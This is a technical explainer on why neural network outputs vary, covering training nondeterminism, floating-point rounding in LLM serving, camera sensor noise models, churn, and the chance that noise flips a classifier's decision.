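# How noisy inputs and training-data order affect the reproducibility of neural network outputs

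## What it means for a network's output to be reproducible

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It combines an input x, such as an image, a recording or a passage of text, with the weights θ through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce an output f(x; θ). Training sets the weights, and in most deployed systems they then stay fixed until someone installs a new version. Mathematically, the same x and θ always give the same output. A deployed system can still give two different answers to what a person would call the same case, usually because x or θ changed without anyone noticing.

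Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared the texts that language models produced on three types of GPU, the parallel chip on which most networks run. One model, Llama-3.2, comes with a template that writes the current date into the instructions before each question. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the network therefore received a different input x for the same question. This alone produced differences on up to 37.6% of prompts in comparisons that otherwise showed none, and the effect looked like a hardware fault until the researchers held the date constant. When the input comes from a camera or scanner, sensor noise changes x at every recording.

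Outputs can also differ because training produced different parameters θ. In 2020 Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained one image classifier 16 times with the same data, settings, software and GPU, and with every deliberate random choice fixed. The 16 networks' accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% overall and from 38.1% to 90.5% on pictures of camels, although accuracy on one class varies more easily because it is measured on fewer images. Replacing one of these networks with another would therefore change the answers for many pictures, even if the pictures stayed the same.

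### Scores, decisions and training

A classifier's raw output is a list of scores, one for each possible answer. Its decision is the answer with the highest score, and the margin is the gap between that score and the second highest. If "cyclist" scores 2.31 and "pedestrian" 2.28, the decision is "cyclist" with a margin of 0.03. A disturbance that shifts the difference between these two scores by less than 0.03 doesn't change the decision, but a larger shift toward "pedestrian" does. A language model makes such a decision for every token (a word or piece of a word), then adds the chosen token to the text and computes new scores. When the system always chooses the top-scoring token, a setting known as greedy decoding or temperature zero, the choice is not deliberately randomized.

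Training usually starts from random weights. The training program takes a small group of examples, a batch, computes the network's scores for them, and measures with a loss function L how far those scores are from the correct answers. It then computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction in which L rises fastest, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; batch)

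In this method, called gradient descent, the learning rate η sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, and training usually takes many epochs, each with the examples in a new random order.

The starting weights, the order of the examples and any random alterations of the training images all come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose entire sequence is determined by one starting number, the seed. The shuffle seed fixes the order of the examples. Pham and colleagues had fixed all the seeds. The remaining variation came from the underlying software libraries, which can load data in parallel, pick whichever routine runs fastest at the time, and round sums differently from run to run. Over thousands of updates, a difference of one bit can result in a different network. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners who answered Pham and colleagues'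 survey, 83.8% did not know about variation from this source or were unsure about it.

### Three claims a system owner might make

An owner who calls a system's outputs reproducible may be claiming any of the following:

- Bit-identical output: the same case yields the same numbers, down to the last binary digit.
- The same decision: the scores may differ slightly, but the chosen answer does not.
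- The same error rate: individual answers may differ, but the share of wrong ones over many cases stays put.

Bit-identical output guarantees the same decision, and the same decision on every case guarantees the same error rate. Neither guarantee works in reverse. Suppose two networks inspect ten parts on a production line:

| Part | Correct answer | Network A | Network B | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
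| 1 | faulty | faulty | faulty | yes |
| 2 | sound | sound | sound | yes |
| 3 | faulty | sound (wrong) | faulty | no |
| 4 | sound | sound | sound | yes |
| 5 | sound | sound | faulty (wrong) | no |
| 6 | faulty | faulty | faulty | yes |
| 7 | sound | faulty (wrong) | sound | no |
| 8 | faulty | faulty | faulty | yes |
| 9 | faulty | faulty | sound (wrong) | no |
| 10 | sound | sound | sound | yes |

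Both networks are 80% accurate, and they disagree on four parts out of ten, the most that two such networks could. Whenever two decisions differ, at least one is wrong, so the disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states this bound formally. If both networks made the same mistakes, they would not disagree at all. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) works through a pair with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which may disagree on as little as 1% of cases or as much as 19%. An owner can work out these limits from the accuracy figures, but not the actual rate of disagreement.

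Churn is the share of identical inputs on which two separately trained networks give different decisions:

churn(A, B) = (number of inputs on which A and B decide differently) / (number of inputs)

Churn is 40% in the table. It is measured with x fixed and θ varying, so it tests whether a decision stays the same after retraining or an update. Measuring it requires training a second network, which costs money. The first network's uncertainty about each answer would be a cheaper substitute. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tested that substitute on eight chemistry datasets. On all eight, one extra training run on resampled data identified the unstable predictions better than the uncertainty did.

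A capture is one recording of a scene, patient or signal by a sensor. A flip is a change in a network's decision between two captures of the same scene, with the weights θ fixed. Checking for flips tests whether a network already in service makes the same decision when only its input x varies.

A negative flip, despite the shared word, concerns a change of weights. It is an input that the old version of a network got right and the updated version gets wrong. If A is the old version and B the update, parts 5 and 9 are negative flips, while parts 3 and 7 are corrections. With more than two possible answers an update can also swap one wrong answer for another, which *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) classes as benign. Negative flips test whether correct decisions survive an update, and they tie individual decisions to the error rate:

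new accuracy = old accuracy + corrections − negative flips

with every term a share of the same inputs. For the table that is 80% + 20% − 20% = 80%. An unchanged accuracy figure is therefore compatible with a good many newly broken cases, provided that as many others improved. The error-rate claim itself needs a plain comparison of accuracy on a large labelled test set, and bit-identity needs a comparison of the raw output files.

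### Rounding and the order of addition

Outputs can also vary when neither x nor θ has changed, because computers round the results of arithmetic. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so each addition may discard some digits, and the order of the additions determines which. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals. Less precise number formats make this worse. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. The totals agree in FP32, a 32-bit format, but differ in the last bit in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models.

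For language models, Thinking Machines Lab attributes changes in the order of additions to the number of requests a server processes together. It disputes the popular explanation that the many parts of a GPU finish at unpredictable moments. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. A server groups several users' requests into a serving batch (unrelated to the batches used in training), and the kernels, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, split up their sums differently for small and large batches. Users can't control the traffic, so the last digits look random to them. A different type of GPU or a new library version can also change the choice of kernel.

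The lab gave the large language model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Once two responses differ, the model generates each later token from different preceding text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that for most requests, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost no consecutive tokens matched after it.

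Outputs diverge at tokens where the margin, the gap in log-probability between the top token and the runner-up, is small. Cooper and colleagues measured margins at 2.6 million token positions, in nats (a margin of 0.1 nats makes the top token about 10% more probable than the runner-up). The median margin ran from 4 to 19 nats depending on the model, far too wide for rounding to change the token. But about 1% of positions had margins below 0.1 nats, and in BF16 a change of GPU typically shifted the margin by 0.063 nats. For small x, the chance that a margin is below x is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift can change the token only if it favors the runner-up, so the chance of a changed token is about half of ρ times the shift. With ρ = 0.1 that comes to about 0.3% per token, and over an answer of 300 tokens to 1 − (1 − 0.00315)³⁰⁰, or about 61%. In the actual tests, 31% to 100%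 of problems gave different texts on at least one pair of GPU types. By this formula, ten times more precision makes changed tokens ten times rarer but never eliminates them.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to measuring all three claims together. They gave one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test at three levels of server load, with greedy decoding. The text changed on 790 problems, so bit-identity, the strictest claim, failed on at least 60% of them. The final answer changed on 33, or 2.5%. Accuracy stayed between 93.71% and 94.01%, well inside the statistical uncertainty of about 1.3 points either way, so the system met the loosest claim.

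The error rate can also vary between runs when a model reasons at length on a small test. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 percentage points on the AIME'24 competition problems, but only 1.04 on the 500 problems of MATH500.

Image classifiers seem to be more robust here, which is unsurprising because they make one decision per input instead of hundreds in a row. In *DeltaNN*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) moved three common classifiers between GPU types and compiler settings and found no changed labels. Converting the networks from one software framework to another did change labels, in the worst case on every image. The conversion tools had slightly altered the weights, so these label changes count as effects of changing θ.

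### What deterministic kernels remove

A batch-invariant kernel keeps varying load from changing the output by adding up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With such kernels, Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 texts came out identical, but a test job that took 26 seconds by default took 42. Two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents the SGLang version, and vLLM's *batch invariance* page lists the NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips on which vLLM supports it.

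Researchers disagree about how much determinism has to slow a system down. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of eleven needed determinism, the whole batch's throughput fell by 56%. Their alternative generates text with the usual fast kernels, recomputes it in fixed-size blocks, and rolls back any token that does not match. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix only the few quantities through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. They report 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and serving with minimal overhead, though this is a company's account of its own system.

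The guarantee of Xin and colleagues covers only one model on one deployment with one set of fixed values. *DiFR* (2025) notes that real services mix GPU types and software, and that in some mixture-of-experts models (networks that send each token through only some of their parts) a token's route can depend on other users' requests. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, across three GPU types. Differences between GPUs disappeared in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and in the twelfth the outputs still diverged on one problem. New kernels can also reintroduce violations of batch invariance, which *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), a study of kernels written by AI agents, confirmed in 19 of 83 released artifacts.

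A tester who wants to measure flips or churn first needs a baseline for how often rounding alone changes the output. The tester stores a set of inputs, checks that the bytes reaching the network are the same each time (which would have caught the date in the Llama template), and runs them repeatedly through unchanged weights on the production hardware, under light and heavy load. If the hardware is fixed and a deterministic mode is working, no output should change. Otherwise some decisions may change, and a flip rate or churn no higher than this baseline is not evidence of an effect from the sensor or from training.

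## Why deployment inputs cannot be made identical to training data

A sensor captures even an unchanged scene slightly differently each time, and a test that replays stored inputs misses this variation. In the video experiments of *Robust Unsupervised Video Anomaly Detection by Multi-Path Frame Prediction* (2020), static backgrounds looked identical to the eye from one frame to the next, but their pixel values fluctuated unpredictably. These fluctuations dominated the training loss of a network that had to predict the next frame.

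### From light to numbers

During an exposure, a camera pixel converts a fraction of the photons that hit it into electrons and stores their charge. Photons arrive at random moments, so the count varies between exposures even under perfectly steady light. This variation is called shot noise. The count follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events and has a variance equal to its mean. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association's standard for testing cameras, treats shot noise as a consequence of basic physics that is equal for all types of cameras.

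A camera can reduce relative shot noise only by collecting more light. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) estimates that a phone's small aperture admits about a hundred times less light than a typical single-lens reflex camera. Relative shot noise falls with the square root of the number of photons collected, so a hundredth of the light means ten times the relative noise. In a more extreme case, Chen, Sohoni and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-Adapted Eigentask Representations for Photon-Limited Optical Readout*, recorded images of handwritten digits with about 33 detected photons per capture, spread over 2,025 pixels. At least 98% of the pixels in such a capture detect no photon, and the photons in the next capture of the same digit land in different places.

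Heat also frees electrons in the sensor, and they mix with those freed by light. This dark current adds a count that grows in proportion to exposure time and has its own Poisson noise. The current rises roughly exponentially with temperature. EMVA's previous release included a rule that dark current doubles with every fixed increase in temperature, but the 2021 release dropped it because many modern sensors no longer follow it. Owners who need to know a camera's dark current have to measure it over the camera's working temperatures.

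Hot pixels have an abnormally high dark current. According to *Denoising the Deep Sky* (2026), which models the sensors of astronomical cameras, they stay in the same places from frame to frame, while a cosmic-ray hit is transient. Hot pixels also accumulate as a camera ages. *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage* (Chapman, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that the density of hot pixels grows with roughly the inverse cube of the pixel size, so halving the width of the pixels makes defects appear about eight times faster per square millimeter.

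The electronics then convert each pixel's charge to a voltage and amplify it, which adds read noise. This noise does not depend on scene brightness, so it matters most in dark areas. Some of it affects a whole row of pixels at once and appears as faint stripes. *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025) traces such stripes partly to power-supply fluctuations, which higher frame rates can make worse.

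Pixels also have slight, permanent differences in offset and sensitivity. These are usually called fixed-pattern noise, a name EMVA considers misleading because the pattern does not vary in time. Two captures from one camera share the same pattern, but a different camera, such as the one that recorded the training data, has a different pattern. Camera firmware often removes these fixed errors even from raw images, as *Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020) points out, but the photon and read noise remain.

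Finally, a converter rounds each voltage to one of a limited number of levels, typically 1,024 on a phone and up to 16,384 on a larger camera. This step, called quantization, adds no variation between captures by itself, because the same voltage always rounds to the same level. However, it can hide a small voltage difference between two captures or enlarge it to a full level.

### The standard noise model

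Engineers usually reduce all this to a short formula for one pixel:

measured value = round(gain × Poisson(μ) + read noise)

Here μ is the mean number of electrons, the gain converts electrons into digital levels, and the read noise is a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. Independent variances add. Before rounding, and with everything in electrons, the standard deviation of a measurement is therefore

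σ = √(μ + σ_read²)

In a sensor with a read noise of 3 electrons, a pixel with a mean signal of 1,000 electrons has a standard deviation of √(1,000 + 9), or about 32 electrons, which is 3% of the signal. For a pixel with a mean of 50 electrons, the standard deviation is √(50 + 9), or about 8 electrons, which is 15%. Nearly all the variation in the brighter pixel is shot noise, so even an amplifier with no read noise would barely reduce it.

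An owner can measure these quantities by photographing an evenly lit surface twice at each of several light levels. Subtracting one image from the other cancels the fixed pattern, and half the variance of the difference is the variance of the random noise in a single image. EMVA plots that variance against the mean brightness. The slope of the line is the gain, and the read noise follows from the line's value at zero light. With a million pixels, each variance estimate has a standard error of 0.14%.

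For very dark images, *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) replaces the model's normal distribution for read noise with a more flexible one and adds a separate term for noise that affects whole rows. *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* reports that a simple linear model without preprocessing is no longer adequate for a growing number of cameras. The formula also describes raw sensor values, but most networks receive much more heavily processed images.

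### From raw values to the network's input

*Mobile Computational Photography* describes how an image signal processor usually turns raw values into a viewable image. The processor subtracts the sensor's reading for black and fills in defective pixels from their neighbors, using a map made at the factory. That map cannot include pixels that turn hot later. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the processor also estimates the other two colors from nearby pixels, which is called demosaicing. Two thirds of the color values in a photograph are therefore estimates, and an error in one pixel spreads to those around it. Chapman and colleagues calculated that demosaicing and JPEG compression can spread two hot pixels within a 5 × 5 box over a 16 × 16 box. A 20-megapixel camera with 128 hot pixels has a 4% chance of containing such a pair. If its pixels are 4 micrometers wide, it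 may develop that many hot pixels in 1.4 years at a high gain setting (ISO 6400).

A camera adjusts several settings based on the scene. Automatic exposure responds to the scene's brightness, and automatic white balance estimates the color of the light from the image and rescales all the pixels to match. A person in a red coat entering at the edge of the frame can therefore change the pixel values of an unchanged wall elsewhere in the image.

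Phones add another source of variation because they often merge several frames into one photograph. The camera records continuously, and when the user presses the shutter, the software picks a frame close to that moment and combines it with others. HDR+, which Google introduced on its Nexus and Pixel phones, merges two to eight frames and weights them by comparing their differences with the expected noise. Pressing the shutter a fraction of a second later can change which frames are merged and how much weight each one gets.

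Devices differ at this stage too. Color filters vary by sensor make and model, and two manufacturers can tune the same processor differently. Some sell the same camera with different color settings in different regions. A software update can also change the processing on a phone already in use.

The processor then compresses the brightness range, usually to 8 or 10 bits per color, and often saves the result as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail. The computer that runs the network then decodes this file and resizes the image. *SysNoise* (2023) compared four common decoding programs and found that they produce different pixel values from the same file, partly because some use a faster approximation of the underlying transform. It also tested eleven resizing methods from two software libraries, and notes that methods with the same name can differ between libraries. An owner can avoid these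 differences, unlike shot noise, by using the same decoding and resizing software for training and deployment.

Better processing cannot completely remove the random part of an input. Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, photographed a small shape in light so weak that the signal was only about 13% of the noise, and trained a network to estimate the shape's position. At its best, the network came close to the precision limit set by the noise in the images. No later processing can exceed that limit, because the images contain only so much information about the position. Denoising software can smooth an image, but it works from one random capture, and the next capture generally yields a slightly different smooth image.

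### The chance of an exact repeat

The noise model also gives the chance that two captures agree in every pixel. The following calculation is an illustration for a hypothetical camera and not a published measurement. It assumes that

- the scene, the lighting, the camera's position and its settings are all exactly constant;
- every pixel has the same mean count and a read noise of 3 electrons;
- the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in all others and in the other capture;
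- the camera only rounds the values to 8 bits, with 40 electrons per level, and does no other processing.

A pixel that collects a mean of 1,000 electrons has a true value of level 25 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.79 levels. It reads 25 in about 47% of captures, 24 or 26 in about 23.5% each, and 23 or 27 in about 3% each. The probability that two captures agree on this pixel is 0.47² + 2 × 0.235² + 2 × 0.03², or about one in three. Many image classifiers take an input of 224 × 224 pixels. The chance that two captures agree on all 50,176 pixels is (1/3)^50,176, or about 10^-24,000. Training on a million captures of the same scene would raise the chance that a new capture matches one of them to only about 10^-23,994.

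| Mean electrons | Standard deviation | Relative noise | Two captures agree at one pixel | They agree at all 50,176 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7 | 15% | 83% | 10^-4,200 |
| 250 | 16 | 6% | 56% | 10^-12,000 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3% | 33% | 10^-24,000 |
| 4,000 | 63 | 1.6% | 18% | 10^-38,000 |

Brighter pixels have less relative noise but repeat less often, because the noise covers more levels.

Independence is the weakest assumption. EMVA makes it for raw values but excludes cameras that demosaic, denoise or sharpen, since all of these mix neighboring pixels. As a crude correction, if only one pixel in a hundred varied independently, the chance of an exact repeat for the 1,000-electron image would still be about 10^-240. Flickering light, vibration and automatic exposure would reduce it further. Exact repeats become likely when the sensor receives almost no light or far too much. With the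 lens cap on, a read noise of 3 electrons almost never crosses a rounding boundary 20 electrons away, and in a completely overexposed image every pixel has the maximum value.

### Other sensors

Electrocardiograms vary for reasons similar to those that affect camera images. An electrocardiograph measures signals of about a thousandth of a volt through electrodes on the skin. The amplifier adds electronic noise, nearby wiring adds a hum at mains frequency, and breathing and muscle tension shift the signal. Filters differ between devices. The electrodes' contact with the skin changes as their gel dries, and a nurse who replaces them will not put them in exactly the same spots. The heartbeat itself is also never quite the same.

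Chen and colleagues give an equation that covers any physical sensor measuring a fixed input u. The average of S captures is

X̄(u) = x(u) + ζ(u)/√S

where x(u) is the sensor's mean output for that input and ζ(u) is random noise with a mean of zero. Averaging 100 captures reduces the noise to a tenth, but no finite number eliminates it. A fixed pattern is part of x(u), so averaging captures from one device does not reduce it at all.

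### Noise and changes of content

The same equation separates noise from changes in content. If someone moves a chair, x(u) changes, and averaging more captures does not remove the difference. Even a noiseless camera would produce inputs that are not in the training set, because a finite set cannot include every object, position and kind of lighting that the system will encounter. If twenty independent yes-or-no properties describe a street scene, such as whether it is raining or whether a cyclist is present, they allow 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, without counting where the cyclist appears in the frame. Collecting more varied training data helps with this problem, while averaging and brighter light help with noise.

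A change in lighting affects both the brightness of an image and its noise. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026), which tests how well networks detect people in low light, simulates darker scenes by converting raw pixel values back into electron counts, thinning these out, and digitizing the result again. The noise then matches that of a real dark photograph. Dimming a finished image would leave too little noise relative to the signal. A pixel with 1,000 electrons has 3% noise, and dividing its value by 20 leaves the noise at 3%, whereas a real measurement of 50 electrons has 15%.

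A network's decisions can stay the same even when its inputs differ from its training data. Networks are useful because they can handle inputs they were not trained on, and noise changes a decision only when its effect exceeds the margin.

### Inputs that can be repeated exactly

A computer can copy a stored image file, a database row or a text prompt without error, so the argument from sensor noise does not apply to systems that receive only such inputs. For the network to receive identical input, however, the software that processes the stored data must also stay the same. Different JPEG decoders can produce different pixels from the same file, and the date in the Llama template can change the text the network receives.

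The hardware must be digital as well. *PixelRNN* (2023) reports an experiment on SCAMP-5, a vision chip that stores and processes values in analog form. Running the same stored training videos through the chip twice did not give the same performance.

A database row may also contain a measurement. A stored blood pressure of 128 stays the same each time the network reads it, but the patient's next reading may be 131. A system can therefore give the same answer every time it reads the record, yet give a different answer when someone measures the patient again. Similarly, testing a camera system only on saved photographs shows whether the computation is repeatable, but not how often a new photograph of the same scene would change the decision.

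## How sensor noise shifts a network's output

A new capture of the same scene may change the network's decision, depending on the size of the margin and how much sensor noise typically shifts it. The network's owner can estimate both from a stored image and the camera's noise model, without taking another photograph.

### From pixel noise to the margin

Let x be the noise-free image of a scene and m the network's margin for it. A capture is x + n, where n contains one random error for each pixel value. If the errors are small, the margin responds to them almost linearly:

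margin of the capture ≈ m + gᵀn = m + g₁n₁ + g₂n₂ + … + g_d n_d

Here d is the number of pixel values and g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. Its first component, g₁, is how much the margin rises when the first pixel value rises by one level. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image varies.

The errors have a mean of zero, so to this approximation the margin stays at m on average. Its variance is

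σ² = gᵀΣg

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each pixel's error, and the other entries describe how far the errors of two pixels rise and fall together. If the errors are independent and all have the same standard deviation s, the formula reduces to σ = s‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared components).

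A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a change of one level in any of them moves the margin by 0.001, up for some and down for others, and the noise is 1.3 levels. The margin's standard deviation σ is then 1.3 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.5. It is this small because most of the errors cancel. If they all pushed the margin the same way, it would move by almost 200.

### The chance of a flip

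The margin's error is a sum of many small contributions, so it roughly follows a normal distribution even if the noise in each pixel does not. If only the top answer and the runner-up compete, the chance that a capture crosses the boundary between them is

p = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Two captures disagree when exactly one of them crosses, which has the probability 2p(1 − p). For σ = 0.5 this gives:

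| Margin m | m/σ | One capture crosses | Two captures disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% | 0.006% |

A case with a margin of 0.5 therefore flips in about one in four pairs of captures, and a case with a margin of 2 flips in about one in 16,000.

A system's overall flip rate depends on how many of its cases have small margins. If a share ρ of cases falls into each unit of margin near zero, the flip rate over all margins is about 0.56ρσ. Halving the noise therefore halves the rate, as with rounding errors in language models. If σ = 0.5 and 10% of cases have a margin below 1, the rate is 2.8%, and about 97% of the flips occur in those cases.

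In practice, an owner knows only the margin of an actual capture, which already includes noise. Two captures each contribute noise, so the difference between their margins has a variance of 2σ². If margins are spread evenly over the relevant range, the chance that the next capture changes the decision is Φ(−m/(σ√2)), where m is now the observed margin. For an observed margin of 2, this chance is 0.23%, almost forty times the figure in the table, because some of these cases have smaller true margins and noise raised the observed value. The formula for p also gives too low a value when three or more answers have nearly equal scores, because any of the others may overtake the first.

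### Estimating σ

The most direct way to estimate σ is to simulate captures. The tester takes the raw values of a stored image, adds random shot noise and read noise according to the camera's noise model, and runs the result through the image processing and network used in deployment. For each capture, the tester records the score of the original answer minus the highest other score, which is negative if the decision has changed. The standard deviation of these differences is the estimate of σ. It is typically within about 7% of the true value with 100 simulated captures, and within about 24% with ten.

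The tester can estimate p without a formula as the share of simulated captures that change the decision, but for a p of 0.003%, the tester would need more than 30,000 captures to expect a single change. Calculating p from σ takes much less computation but assumes that the normal distribution holds far into its tail. A stored image already contains noise, and the simulation adds more, so an average of many captures is a better starting point if the owner has one.

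Estimating the effect of noise from the gradient takes even less computation. Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, computed the gradient with one backward pass through the network, the same procedure that training uses, and predicted how much an output score would vary under noise. They compared these predictions with the variation in scores across ten noisy copies of each test image in a set of bird photographs. The predictions matched well for mild noise and less well for stronger noise, partly because the linear approximation breaks down and partly because ten copies give only a rough estimate of the variation.

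Their most sensitive images tended to show low-contrast objects, and the network classified these images with high confidence without noise. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a decision is stable. The values in the table depend on m/σ, and σ differs from image to image.

A third method computes the mean and variance of the values after each layer, which replaces repeated sampling with a single pass. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) uses it for networks whose weights are random. The same calculation could in principle start from the variance of the pixels, but it assumes that the values at every layer are normally distributed.

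### How noise with a zero mean moves the average output

Noise can shift a network's average margin because networks are not linear. A linear response would leave the average unchanged. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Suppose such a unit has an input of 0, and noise makes it +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output is then 1 or 0, averaging 0.5, whereas the output without noise is 0.

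For a smooth function, the next term of the approximation gives the size of this effect:

average margin ≈ m + ½ tr(HΣ)

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the input, and tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. For independent noise of equal strength s, the shift is ½s² times the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel. In a network made only of rectified linear units, these derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the shift comes from the kinks, so a tester has to find it by simulating noisy captures from an image. The shift is the average margin of the simulated captures minus the margin of the original image.

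Doubling the noise doubles σ but quadruples the shift, so the shift matters little for mild noise and can dominate for strong noise. The formula for p accounts for the shift if m is replaced with the shifted margin. In the case with a margin of 2, a shift of −1.5 reduces the margin to 0.5 and raises the flip rate from 0.006% to 27%. A shift of −4 would reduce the margin to −2, so nearly every capture would get the same wrong answer and the flip rate would again be 0.006%.

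Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, tested an extreme case by replacing photographs entirely with random black and white pixels. NASNetAlarge, one of the best image classifiers of its time, labeled all of these images "window screen", although no two were alike. Its confidence was higher than for undisturbed photographs. A low flip rate therefore does not show that noise is harmless, so an owner also needs to check accuracy on noisy images.

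### Noise that image processing has correlated

Image processing mixes neighboring pixels, so their errors are no longer independent. Whether this makes the margin more or less variable depends on the gradient. Take two neighboring pixels, each with noise of one level:

| Gradient | Variance with independent noise | Variance with a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pixels raise the margin: (1, 1) | 2 | 3.8 |
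| One raises it, the other lowers it: (1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 |

Correlated errors add up in the first row, where the margin depends on the overall brightness of the two pixels, and cancel in the second, where it depends on the contrast between them. Smoothing usually also reduces the total amount of noise. The remaining noise forms larger blotches, which affect a network that relies on broad patches of color more than one that relies on fine texture.

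Rodner and colleagues' experiments on photographs of flowers and pets are consistent with correlated noise doing either more or less damage than independent noise. Noise in a pixel's intensity, which changes its red, green and blue values together, reduced accuracy more than independent noise in the three colors. But shifting the hue of each pixel by a different random amount reduced accuracy noticeably, while shifting the whole image by one random amount had little effect.

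A common shortcut is to add independent noise to finished JPEG images. This uses the wrong noise covariance Σ, so the resulting flip rate can be too high or too low. Adding the noise to the raw sensor values and then running the camera's own processing avoids this problem.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

Adversarial perturbations, which are very small changes calculated to alter a network's decision, are a poor guide to the effects of sensor noise. Under the linear approximation, the most damaging perturbation of length ε points against the gradient and lowers the margin by ε‖g‖. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction changes the margin by ε‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradient. In d dimensions, this cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, because the squares of a direction's d components add to 1. Random noise of the same length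 therefore typically changes the margin about √d times less, which is about 388 times less for a 224 × 224 color image (d = 150,528).

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) studied both kinds of robustness in simpler classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear networks in *Robustness of classifiers*. They also studied intermediate cases, where an attacker can use only k randomly chosen directions out of d and picks the worst combination of them. The smallest perturbation that changes the decision is then about √(d/k) times as long as it would be if the attacker could use every direction. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long, which may still be too faint to see.

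Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 random images for each. The measured length was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one, for values of k from d down to d/100. The case closest to sensor noise, a single random direction (k = 1), is well outside that range. The mathematical result applies to this case only if the decision boundary is extremely flat, with a radius of curvature at least 5d times the distance from the image to the boundary, or about 750,000 times for an image of the size above. They could not measure this radius, but they estimated the curvature from two-dimensional slices, which suggested that the weaker condition for k = d/1,000 holds. The condition for a single direction is sufficient but not necessary, so the factor √d may well hold without it.

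The factor also fails when the noise is not random with respect to the gradient. Flickering light changes all pixels together, in one direction of the input space. If the network responds strongly to overall brightness, this direction lies close to the gradient and high dimension gives little protection. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, and an invisible combination changed the label to "pineapple".

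Stronger noise causes a third kind of failure. The pixels' first-order contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, but their second-order contributions may not. If most of the second-order contributions have the same sign, the mean shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, d, while the shift's standard deviation, σ, grows only in proportion to √d.

### Early experiments with added noise

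Rodner and colleagues tested three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and GoogLeNet, on fine-grained recognition, the task of telling apart similar categories such as 200 species of North American birds. Setting 4% of the pixels to black, a change people hardly notice, reduced performance on the birds by 20% for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and by 10% for VGG19. On flower photographs, intensity noise with a standard deviation of 16 levels out of 255 reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 87.0% to 43.6%.

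In the same study, mirroring the bird photographs left AlexNet's accuracy unchanged at 62.56% but changed the label AlexNet gave to 14% of them. VGG19 and GoogLeNet lost less than 0.3 points of accuracy and changed about 10% of their labels. Noise, like mirroring, can change a network's answers without changing its accuracy.

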